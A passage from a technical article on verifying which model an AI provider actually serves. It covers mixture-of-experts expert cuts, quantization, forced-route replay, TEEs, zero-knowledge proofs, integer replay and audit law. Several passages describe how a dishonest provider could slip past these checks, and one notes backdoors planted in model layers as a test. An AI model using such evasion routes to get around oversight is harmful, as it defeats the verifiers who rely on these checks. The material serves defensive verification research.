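Part of the damage comes from a change in scale. The mixing weights add up to 1, so using fewer experts gives each a larger weight. If the experts' outputs are similar in size and mostly unrelated, the squared size of their weighted sum is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights, that sum doubles from 8 × (1/8)² = 1/8 for eight experts to 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 for four, and quadruples to 1/2 for two. In the three layers that Kim and colleagues list, the variance of the output rose by nearly as much, by a factor of 1.8 to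 1.9 with four experts and 3.7 to 3.9 with two.

The larger output then has too much influence on the vector that enters the next layer, which can change which experts the model selects there. The researchers found that routing moved further from normal as they reduced the number of experts. If a verifier replayed the whole answer with eight experts, the two runs would therefore differ by more than the four missing experts.

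These effects are large compared with those that replay methods have already detected. Using 8-bit weights changed MMLU scores by less than half a point in tests by Cai and colleagues, while halving the number of experts lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by seven points. Token-DiFR or the logit distances would therefore probably reveal an uncorrected cut from eight experts to four. However, this is an inference from studies that used different models, and a benchmark score doesn't translate directly into gaps between tokens.

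A provider that used the correction would be harder to catch. Using four experts then cost only half a point on GSM8K, so an audit based on that benchmark would miss it. Kim and colleagues also let the number of experts vary from token to token. On eight tests of knowledge and common sense, using an average of 7.5 experts with the correction scored 75.1%, compared with 74.4% for the normal eight, although they had picked the best setting for each test. A provider could save about 6% of the expert computation this way without lowering those scores. It is unknown how many tokens a replay method would need to detect such a small cut.

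There is even less evidence about a single altered expert. Quantization changes every expert at once, so the results for 4-bit weights say little about changing one. If tokens were spread evenly across experts, an altered expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would process one token in 16 at its layer. The simulated sampling bug was also rare, affecting 1% of tokens, and detecting it required 10,000 tokens and a detector that focused on extreme scores. But that bug changed the output token directly, while one expert's output is combined with those of seven others and then passes through the remaining layers.

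Overridden routes may be the hardest deviation to see in the output. In the earlier experiment with 32 alternative routes, changing the route at one layer hardly affected the probability of the correct next token for most tokens. Comparing tokens would therefore probably miss occasional overrides, and the verifier would have to rely on the margin test, whose false-alarm and detection rates on real routing logs are unknown.

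Researchers could fill these gaps with existing tools. Qwen3-30B-A3B's weights are public, and vLLM can report which experts the model selected. They could serve the model with seven experts, swap two experts' weights, or redirect tokens from the busiest expert to the next best, and then run the same comparisons on matched and mismatched GPUs.

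## Who can run the checks when the weights are secret or the provider is distrusted?

Replay requires the weights, the inputs and the provider's records. A customer has the prompts but often not the weights. The provider has everything but also has a reason to report a match. Someone else can do the replay if they get the missing parts, though every arrangement leaves somebody to trust:

| Who replays | Where the weights go | Whom the verifier still has to trust |
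|---|---|---|
| A user of an open-weight model | The user's own machine | The source of the reference weights |
| An auditor at the provider's site | A replay machine that stays on the site | The auditor and the supplier of the replay machine |
| A program inside a TEE | The TEE's protected memory | The chip's manufacturer, and anyone with physical access to the chip |

### Users with open weights

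In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a system for checking secret models but note that access to the weights makes verification "strictly easier". The user still needs the provider's routes, its random seed and any text it adds to the prompt. The user doesn't have to trust these records, because false ones would normally cause a mismatch or fail the margin test.

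A user could run the checks on a single GPU. DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, but one of its layers takes up only about 11.5, so the user could load one layer at a time and pass all the sampled answers through it before loading the next. With a disk that reads 5 gigabytes per second, loading the whole model once takes just over two minutes. A bigger problem than memory is that the user's GPU may differ from the provider's. In the DiFR experiments, such a mismatch hid small faults.

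The user also has to convince other people. A regulator that receives a complaint can't tell whether the provider served a bad answer or the user invented one. Jin and colleagues mention that the provider can sign its commitments. This would settle the question, because the user could show records that only the provider could have signed.

### Auditors on the provider's premises

A developer that won't release its weights may still let an auditor replay answers on its premises. Customers then have to trust the auditor to be honest and competent, and the developer has to trust it not to leak anything. The developer and the auditor also have to agree on whose machine runs the replay, because the developer could rig its own machine to report a match, and the auditor could use its machine to secretly copy the weights.

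*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a solution for the hardest case, in which two rival governments inspect each other's data centers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it as a working paper, and it also appeared on the forum LessWrong. The design is a draft and has not been tested.

Cankaya would put at least three small computer clusters in an isolated room at the data center. The provider trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three receive the same records and repeat the same computation, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match. By default, the result contains little more than the hashes of the records they checked, and the provider sees a copy of everything that leaves. Neither government has to trust the other's chips, but both need guards and inspectors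 to make sure nobody has tampered with the cables or equipment.

Replaying a large model takes fast processors, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore gives each party a simple, trusted computer that controls a fast, untrusted one. The simple computer sends the fast one the inputs but not the provider's claimed output, so the fast one can't copy it.

The provider could still cheat in one way, by serving a 4-bit copy of the model and secretly loading the same copy on the replay machine. That machine would then reproduce the wrong output without being given it. The verifier therefore has to control which weights and software the replay machine loads.

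### AFTUNE: replay inside a TEE

The system that Jin and colleagues built, AFTUNE, checks fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) as well as ordinary use. The provider runs the model on normal GPUs and needs a TEE only for the check:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights before service begins.
2. It groups the layers into blocks, for example of four layers each. While answering a request, it records vectors at the boundaries between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer.
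3. The customer picks a block. A program inside the TEE loads that block's weights and recorded vectors and checks them against the hashes.
4. The program reruns the block and compares its output with the recorded one. The customer learns only whether the check passed.

The comparison uses the relative error, where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector:

relative error = ‖recomputed − recorded‖ / ‖recorded‖

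The check fails if this exceeds a fixed limit. The program loads one block at a time, so it doesn't need enough memory to hold the whole model. The tests used a trusted execution environment (TEE) on an Intel processor with 16 gigabytes of protected memory.

The researchers tested two language models and two image models, none of them a mixture of experts. The ranges below cover blocks of one to four layers. Larger blocks add less latency and need less storage but take longer to check.

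| Model | Added latency | Storage per request | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 7–15% | 0.9–3.2 MB | 18–27 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–14% | 0.8–3.8 MB | 6–13 seconds |
| DINOv2-Giant (images) | 11–24% | 2.6–8.6 MB | About 5 seconds |
| ViT-Large (images) | 14–25% | 1.1–3.0 MB | About 5 seconds |

The storage figures imply very short requests. Each Qwen3-14B vector has 5,120 numbers, and with one-layer blocks the system kept the vectors at every fourth boundary. At 16 bits per number, 3.2 megabytes would cover only about 30 tokens, so a thousand-token answer would need around 100 megabytes.

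Jin and colleagues calculated their detection rates from the sampling formula instead of measuring them. If a provider replaced all of Llama-3.1-8B's layers during one training step, checking a random 20% of blocks would catch it 87% of the time with four-layer blocks and 98% with two-layer blocks. If it changed only a tenth of the parameters, checking half of the blocks would catch it 50% of the time with four-layer blocks and 75% with two-layer blocks.

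They did measure what happens when the check reaches an altered block. They used two published methods to plant backdoors (hidden changes that make a model misbehave on certain inputs) in four layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The affected blocks' outputs clearly differed from the clean model's.

Numerical precision is a more serious limitation. In BF16, a 16-bit format, honest reruns often differed by about as much as the small changes an attacker would need to make to the recorded vectors to alter the model's prediction, so no threshold could separate the two without many false alarms. The AFTUNE paper notes that a provider would rarely have time to compute such changes while a user waits, but it still recommends at least 32-bit precision for checking answers. DeepSeek-V3's published weights are 8-bit, and serving them at 32 bits would take four times the memory. The overheads in the table also appear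 to come from AFTUNE's default 16-bit setting, so they may be too low for 32-bit checks.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the provider would also have to commit to its routes, and the program in the TEE would need forced-route replay and the margin test. The experts in one DeepSeek-V3 layer take up about 45 gigabytes at 32 bits, far more than the test machine's 16, but memory should be manageable because the program could load them one at a time, at 176 megabytes each.

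The customer still has to trust the TEE, which sits in the provider's own building. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on TEEs from their analysis and acknowledge that a broken TEE would undermine the whole system. They also warn that a provider can learn a customer's habits by watching when the TEE runs and which blocks it loads. They prefer to start checking after all the work is finished. That isn't possible for a public service that runs continuously, so its customers should pick blocks uniformly at random to keep the provider from learning a pattern.

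### Requests and machines outside the sample

All of these arrangements sample requests from a log that the provider keeps. If the provider answers a tenth of its customers with a cheaper model and never logs those answers, replaying every logged request would not reveal the substitution.

Customers can help expose missing entries. Suppose the provider has to send a signed commitment with every answer and publish a daily Merkle root over all the commitments. A customer can then ask for the sibling hashes that prove its answer was included. If the provider leaves out 10,000 answers and customers check one answer in a thousand at random, the chance that at least one customer notices is over 99.99%.

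This doesn't help with requests from the provider's own staff, or with a second deployment on undeclared machines whose users don't expect commitments.

Independent traffic records would expose unlogged requests on the declared machines. In Cankaya's design, simple devices called network taps copy the data entering and leaving a group of machines and send the verifier only hashes of it. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the provider must produce the matching data for replay. An unlogged request would still pass through the tap, and the provider would have to explain it.

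The verifier would learn little about routing from the taps. For machines that answer users, Cankaya's monitored boundary can be as small as a group of a few hundred processors. The heavy traffic between GPUs then stays inside the group, so the taps don't have to record it. DeepSeek's 320-GPU unit could be one such group. The taps would capture its prompts and answers but not the vectors traveling between experts, so the verifier would still need committed routes and replay.

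In an optional part of the proposal, the verifier could test the topology disclosure by asking a server for a random piece of the data it is supposed to hold and timing the reply. Reading a server's own main memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server adds one or two microseconds. A slow reply could therefore show that expert 17's weights are not on the declared node. Cankaya says that, to his knowledge, nobody has demonstrated this between servers. Even a fast reply wouldn't prove that the model uses those weights.

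The verifier could also fill a machine's memory with random data and then ask for random parts of it. If the machine can return them all, and can't fetch them from elsewhere, it has no room left for an undeclared model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of machines, and hours for their disks. The check would interrupt service, and the provider could load an undeclared model afterwards unless the taps recorded all incoming files.

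None of this works for a data center the verifier doesn't know about. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the plan requires at least a trusted way of tracking chips. Cankaya agreed, calling this a very important problem that is more political than technical, and left it out of the proposal. The unique keys in GPUs such as the H100 could help the verifier tell devices apart in an inventory, but the verifier would also need sales and shipping records to know how many devices the inventory should list.

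### Objections to the low-trust proposal

Another commenter argued that replay would place a far greater burden on providers than the proposal suggests. An exact rerun requires every part of the software, including vendors' unpublished code, to give the same result each time, and any update could break this. Providers would have to freeze their software or keep retesting it. The commenter expected this burden to drive both honest and forbidden work to unmonitored machines.

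Cankaya replied that the software for running models usually gives identical results under fixed conditions. In his tests, the only exceptions were operations whose parts finish in an unpredictable order. The verifier mainly needs to know the order in which numbers are added, which he thinks reveals almost no trade secrets. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them.

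Exact replay requires more record-keeping for a large mixture-of-experts deployment than for a small dense model such as Qwen3-4B, on which Cankaya demonstrated it. He lists the hardware type, the weights in their served format, the division of the model among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size, and states that only the batch size changes during service. But in a mixture-of-experts deployment, experts also move during service, and the software may choose a different copy of an expert for each batch. The provider would have to record these changes too, and for some 8-bit formats it would also have to record the contents of the whole batch.

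Commenters also questioned the argument for deterrence. Cankaya assumes that a government would cheat only if it expected to go undetected, so random checks need to catch it only once. This works if a flag reliably means cheating. But his system would also use AI programs to judge whether someone is using a model for a forbidden purpose, and these programs would raise false alarms. A cheater could keep its violations rare enough to pass for false alarms, while the verifier learned to dismiss flags.

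According to the proposal, a mismatch can come from cheating, a memory error or a mistake by the checking software. The proposal calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms and a pre-agreed procedure for determining the cause of each one. It leaves the details of an investigation for later. The objection is weaker when the only question is which model is running, since that requires no judgment about a user's purpose. But any replay that allows for rounding still needs a measured false-alarm rate before a flag can justify an accusation.

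### What current oversight requires

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) applies the requirement to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and annual audits begin a year later. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

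According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor must evaluate whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, assess its internal controls, identify material deviations and recommend improvements. None of the duties in this summary concerns which model is answering users.

The enrolled bill from the Illinois General Assembly requires developers to publish a report before they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, and to explain how they determine when a model is "substantially modified". Whether a switch to 4-bit weights or fewer experts per token counts would therefore depend partly on the developer's own criteria. It also requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer promised in its framework to compare the hashes of tested and deployed weights, an auditor would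 presumably have to check that it did so.

Even then, an annual audit would work poorly for spot checks. If a provider kept its routing logs for only the 90 days that Fields recommends, an annual auditor could examine at most a quarter of the year's traffic. The duties also fall on developers, so companies that only host other developers' open-weight models, such as the vendors that serve Kimi K2, appear to be exempt.

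In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. It is unclear whether these evaluators will be able to check which model is running, since permission to test a model doesn't automatically include access to the servers that handle customer requests. The evaluators would need weight hashes from those servers to compare with the hashes of the model they tested, and a way to randomly sample real traffic.

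## Could stronger proofs replace the three measures?

Fields calls weight hashes, topology disclosure and spot checks the closest approximation to a proof of routing that current hardware allows. Other methods might do better. Trusted hardware on every GPU could ensure that only the declared routing code runs. A cryptographic proof could show that a route is correct without revealing the weights. Exact arithmetic could remove the tolerance that replays now need because rounding can vary even when the operator is honest.

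### Trusted hardware on every GPU

A TEE's signed measurement contains hashes of the firmware, operating system, serving program and settings that a machine started with. The verifier learns which program is running and can read its code to see how it treats every token. If the measured program includes the router, the top-k selection and the code that sends vectors to other GPUs, the verifier can confirm that it has no instructions for diverting tokens to idle experts, and so doesn't need a record of each route.

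For this to work in a large deployment, all the machines have to form one trusted group. The processor and the GPUs in a server have separate TEEs. Software in the processor's TEE can request each GPU's signed report, check it, and set up a secret key with that GPU. They use the key to encrypt and authenticate everything they exchange. GPUs and servers can set up keys with each other in the same way. The software also has to check the weights as it loads them, as Tinfoil's Modelwrap does.

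A verifier can combine the TEEs' reports, even though each TEE attests only to its own local work, as Fields objects. Suppose GPU 5 sends a token's vector to expert 17 on GPU 41. Both GPUs have proved that they run the declared code, and they share a key. The key shows that the vector came from GPU 5 and the reply from GPU 41. The proofs show that the declared router selected expert 17 and that the declared code applied that expert's weights. The same reasoning applies to all 464 expert computations for the token. It fails if one GPU has no TEE or if vectors cross an unprotected link.

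According to Cai and colleagues, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs both support TEEs. They measured the cost by serving Llama-3-8B on one H100, a Hopper GPU:

| Measure | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | −15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | −2.9% |
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | +9.2% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | +16.2% |

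Providers usually serve many requests at once and charge by the token, so the 2.9% loss is the most relevant figure for them. But it comes from a dense model on a single GPU, where no vectors travel between GPUs, so it doesn't measure the slowdown from encrypting that traffic. In DeepSeek-V3, the vectors for one token's 464 expert computations take up about 3.3 megabytes on the way out (at 8 bits per number) and 6.7 megabytes on the way back (at 16 bits). At 1,850 tokens per second, the average per GPU in the 144-GPU layout described earlier, each GPU would have to encrypt up to about 18 gigabytes per second.

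A valid measurement also doesn't mean that the program is correct. A properly signed deployment could have contained the compiler bug that affected Anthropic's models in 2025. Faulty memory can corrupt an expert's output without changing any code. The verifier must also be able to inspect the code behind the hash, which is why Cai and colleagues say the approach needs open-source software components. If a provider's serving software is proprietary, an auditor would need to inspect it.

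Published hardware attacks have weakened the evidence from TEEs, and a large group is more exposed because it has more machines to attack. If a provider extracts the keys of one server in DeepSeek's 40-server unit, it can falsify the results of the experts on that server, about one in 40 of the unit's experts. Separate keys for each pair of machines would limit the damage, whereas one key for the whole group would let the provider forge messages from any of the other machines too.

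### Proving a route without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing all of its inputs. The provider publishes a hash of its weights and sends a proof with each answer. The verifier can check the proof without a GPU, the weights or trusted hardware.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies this technique to DeepSeek-V3, including its routing. Its system, ZK-DeepSeek, divides the model into components such as matrix multiplication, the sigmoid function and expert selection. It generates proofs for small pieces of each component and merges them step by step into a single proof.

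Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the work, so the method uses a shortcut. Suppose a layer multiplies the vector (1, 2) by a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (5, 6). The correct result is (13, 16). Choose a random number z and use its powers to combine the numbers in each row:

1 × (3 + 4z) + 2 × (5 + 6z) = 13 + 16z

The provider's claimed result must give the same value when combined in the same way. If the provider claims (13, 17), the combined value is 13 + 17z, which matches only if z is zero. For larger matrices, a false result can pass for only a few values of z out of an enormous range. For an a × n matrix multiplied by an n × b one, the number of constraints in the proof falls from a·n·b to roughly a·n + n·b. In the largest test, with 24 tokens and a 7,168 × 512 matrix, that reduces the number from 88 million to 3.8 million.

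To prove a top-k selection, the provider lists the experts' scores from highest to lowest and proves that each score is at least as large as the next and that the list contains exactly the same scores as the original. The second proof uses another random number, z. If the original scores are 5, 9 and 6, the product (z − 5)(z − 9)(z − 6) is the same whatever order the scores are in, but replacing the 9 with a 7 would almost certainly change it. Once both proofs are done, the first k scores in the sorted list are the top k. To show which experts they belong to, the proof also has to bind each score to its expert's number, for example by sorting the two together.

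ZK-DeepSeek follows DeepSeek-V3's two-stage selection of groups and experts. It also includes the biases, the experts' calculations and the weighted sum. A complete proof would therefore fully cover the third and fourth claims, and the published hash would tie the proof to fixed weights.

Wang timed individual components on a desktop workstation but did not time an expert network or produce a proof of a complete answer. Each figure below is for one component in one layer, processing 24 tokens:

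| Component | Proving time |
|---|---|
| Selecting groups and experts | 41 minutes |
| Sigmoid scores for 256 experts | 48 minutes |
| Softmax in the attention part | 11 hours |
| One attention matrix product | 57 hours |

Each finished proof is only 32 to 36 kilobytes and takes about a third of a second to check. But proving just the sigmoid scores and the selection in all 58 mixture-of-experts layers would take about three and a half days for 24 tokens. A verifier with the weights can recompute one layer's router with 1.8 million multiplications per token, which takes a fraction of a second.

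About 95% of the time for the matrix product went into proofs about the weights, which Wang says the provider can reuse. Reusing them would save a lot of time, but it creates a security problem if z stays the same. The random check works because the provider must commit to its result before it learns z. A provider that already knows z can search for a wrong result that gives the right combined value. A secure version would need a fresh z after each commitment or some other protection.

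One expert has 12 times as many parameters as the tested matrix, so at the same rate, proving its weights would take about 27 days. Proving the weights of all 14,848 experts even once would take around 1,100 years on one workstation. The work can be divided among many machines, and Wang expects a GPU version to be faster "by several orders of magnitude". A thousandfold speedup would reduce the total to about a year on one machine.

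Another limitation is that the proofs apply only to a converted version of DeepSeek-V3. Floating-point arithmetic is inefficient to prove, so ZK-DeepSeek uses only integers, which increases the model's size from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes. Wang also approximates some extremely rare weight values. The paper doesn't compare the converted model's accuracy with the original's. A provider that serves the ordinary floating-point version couldn't use these proofs for its answers, because rounding could lead the two versions to choose different experts.

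Wang concludes that verifiable AI through zero-knowledge proofs is "already within reach", but the timings support only the narrower conclusion that the routing rule can be expressed as a proof. Proof systems for dense models are more advanced. *TensorCommitments* reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes 803 seconds to prove an answer that LLaMA2-13B generates in about 10 seconds. A provider could run such a proof for an occasional audit, but not for every request.

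### What *TensorCommitments* proves

*TensorCommitments* itself adds far less overhead. For the same 10-second LLaMA2-13B answer, the provider needs an extra 98.6 milliseconds (0.97% of the generation time) and the verifier needs 12 milliseconds (0.12%). The verifier downloads 880 bytes per answer and doesn't need a GPU. In the main results, which cover four models of 9 to 14 billion parameters, the provider's overhead stayed below 1%.

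The method has low overhead because it checks only a sample of values. The provider turns the vectors inside the model into a polynomial, a formula that passes through all their values, and commits to it. The remaining steps are those of a spot check, with short proofs in place of sibling hashes. The verifier recomputes each sampled value from its committed inputs and the model's weights.

The cryptography proves that the opened values are the ones the provider committed to, but not that the model produced the unopened values. *TensorCommitments* states that it "does not prove full inference correctness". Like other spot checks, it depends on sampling and tolerances.

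In its tests, the method detected 90% of cases where the provider used 4-bit weights, compared with 62% for TOPLOC's fingerprints. It detected 99% of cases where the provider skipped layers, compared with 97% for TOPLOC.

One experiment shows that random sampling still matters. When the verifier always checked the layers where changes affect the answer most, a provider that knew this policy could alter the other layers. Every such change escaped detection, although only 4% of attacks both escaped and changed the output. With purely random selection, 20% of attacks escaped and 11% also changed the output. The predictable policy protects the answer better, but it lets a provider save money on the layers it knows won't be checked.

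The method also needs a one-time setup that generates secret numbers and then destroys them. Anyone who kept the secrets could open a commitment to false values. A Merkle tree built with SHA-256 has no such secrets.

### Replay in integer arithmetic

With exact replay, the verifier still checks only a sample of the work but can reject any difference, however small. Integer arithmetic makes this possible because adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the space reserved for it. In the earlier rounding example, 1,230 plus two 4s would always come to 1,238.

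*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes tritify, an engine that runs entire models in integer arithmetic. It stores each weight as an integer between −265,720 and 265,720, with one scale per matrix. Tables of precomputed integers replace functions such as the exponential. The router compares integer scores and breaks ties by expert number. With the same input, settings and schedule of work, every machine should choose the same experts.

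The largest test used GLM-4.5-Air, a mixture-of-experts model with 107 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer. Its integer weights take up 427 gigabytes, about twice what they would at 16 bits per parameter. A laptop held the routers and attention parts, and two servers held the experts. The three machines took 633.6 seconds, including setup, to produce a seven-token answer when asked for the capital of France. A single machine that loaded the experts from disk as needed gave the same answer, and the hashes of the internal values matched after each of the 46 layers.

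This is strong evidence that moving experts between machines doesn't change the result. But the engine is much slower than a commercial service. It doesn't yet reuse attention data from earlier tokens, and Karim doesn't claim that it is faster than ordinary software. The paper also has no results for NVIDIA GPUs, the main hardware in the deployments discussed so far.

Karim compared the integer engine with a 32-bit floating-point version of each model on a 32-token text. The two agreed on 508 of 512 routing decisions for OLMoE-1B-7B, a small mixture-of-experts model, and on 448 of 480 in the first 16 layers of GLM-4.5-Air. GLM's 6.7% disagreement rate is not far below the 10% between SGLang and Megatron, although the models and tests differ. An integer replay therefore can't check an ordinary floating-point service exactly. The provider has to serve the integer version, and the developer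 has to declare that version as the model. The paper has no benchmark scores for the language models, so it is unclear whether the changed routes affect answer quality.

Hashes can match even when every machine runs the same wrong computation, as happened during the development of tritify. OLMoE's configuration file omits a small constant used to keep the model's internal values in a stable range. An early version of tritify assumed a value of 0.000001 instead of the correct 0.00001, and its routes agreed with the reference only 45.5% of the time. Karim ran this version on six machines, including two Raspberry Pis, and the result still matched the single-machine hash. The verifier therefore still needs a complete declaration of the model's settings.

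The engine also doesn't solve the batch problem. It scales vectors together, as some 8-bit formats do, so another user's request can still change the rounding. The provider would have to use fixed batches or record them. Karim notes that DetLLM, a separate project by N. Barry, avoids this problem but has run only Qwen3-0.6B, a small dense model. Karim's company sells services built on tritify. The preprint was still missing some of the material needed to reproduce the results, and it leaves the protocol for checking a dishonest server to future work.

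### Reproducing a GPU's arithmetic on a CPU

In *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), the provider keeps its GPUs and floating-point formats, and the verifier reproduces the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor.

NVIDIA GPUs multiply matrices with special units called Tensor Cores, whose exact arithmetic NVIDIA documents only in part. The researchers worked it out by feeding in carefully chosen numbers. To find which products the hardware adds together, they placed large numbers that cancel out among very small ones. A Tensor Core adds a group of numbers by lining them up with the largest and cutting off digits that are too small. The small numbers therefore disappear if they share a group with the large ones, but survive if the large ones cancel in an earlier group.

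These tests showed that GPUs of the A100's generation add eight products to a running total, then add the next eight. The H100's generation adds all 16 products in one step and keeps one more binary digit. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, built their own software models of these units and also report that results differ between GPU generations. These differences help explain why a verifier may compute different routes than an honest provider does when they use different types of GPU.

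The simulators matched the GPUs bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, but they are slow for large matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, depending on the number format and the GPU being simulated.

That may still be fast enough for spot checks. At the rate measured for the H100's 8-bit format, recomputing one DeepSeek-V3 expert for one token would take about 0.03 seconds, and all 464 expert computations for a token about 12 seconds. Recomputing a thousand-token answer in full would take at least six hours. The verifier could require the recomputed output to match the recorded one exactly. This would remove a weakness of AFTUNE, which must tolerate rounding differences between honest runs that are about as large as the differences some attacks cause.

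Badash and colleagues say that the verifier only needs to know which GPU the provider used, which applies to a single Tensor Core operation. In a DeepSeek-V3 router, each score is a sum of 7,168 products, or 448 groups of 16, and the software sets the order in which the groups are added. The verifier also needs to know that order, which batch-invariant kernels keep fixed. Hawkeye does not yet cover attention or whole models, and the tests did not include Blackwell GPUs.

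Exact floating-point replay has worked for fine-tuning complete models. In *REPLAYAUDIT*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) used software with a fixed order of operations to reproduce 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They did not test the method on a service that answers users.

### Where the original claim still holds

The methods differ in what they establish and how close they are to use:

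| | TEEs on every GPU | Zero-knowledge proof | Exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it establishes | The declared code handled every token on the attested machines | A given answer follows from the committed weights | The sampled work matches the declared computation exactly |
| What the verifier must trust | The chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the machines | The cryptography | Its own replay machine |
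| Measured cost | 2.9% of throughput on one busy H100 | 41 minutes to prove one layer's expert selection for 24 tokens | 634 seconds for a seven-token answer with tritify |
| Hardware | TEEs in every processor and GPU, with protected links | Any, but far more computing time | Any for tritify, known GPU types for Hawkeye |
| Maturity | Works on a single GPU | Components only | Small demonstrations |

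For a model that fits on one GPU, Fields's claim is too pessimistic. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on an H100. All 128 experts in each layer are then on the same device, so there is no gap between GPUs to close. A TEE that measures the weights, settings and routing code covers every token, including those a spot check doesn't sample. The verifier has to trust the hardware, but it already has to do so to rely on a weight hash from a provider it distrusts.

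The claim is more plausible for a model spread over hundreds of GPUs. TEEs could cover its routing too, but only if they protect every device and link, and the overhead of doing so can't be inferred from single-GPU measurements. If any part is unprotected, the verifier still needs spot checks on the computations that pass through it. Even a fully protected deployment would benefit from occasional replay to find software bugs and faulty hardware.

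The claim also holds when the verifier won't trust hardware in the provider's building, as in an agreement between rival governments. Without TEEs, the verifier of an open model has to rely on sampled replay. If the weights are secret and no auditor may use them, only a zero-knowledge proof would be enough, and current systems are too slow to produce one for a large mixture-of-experts model.
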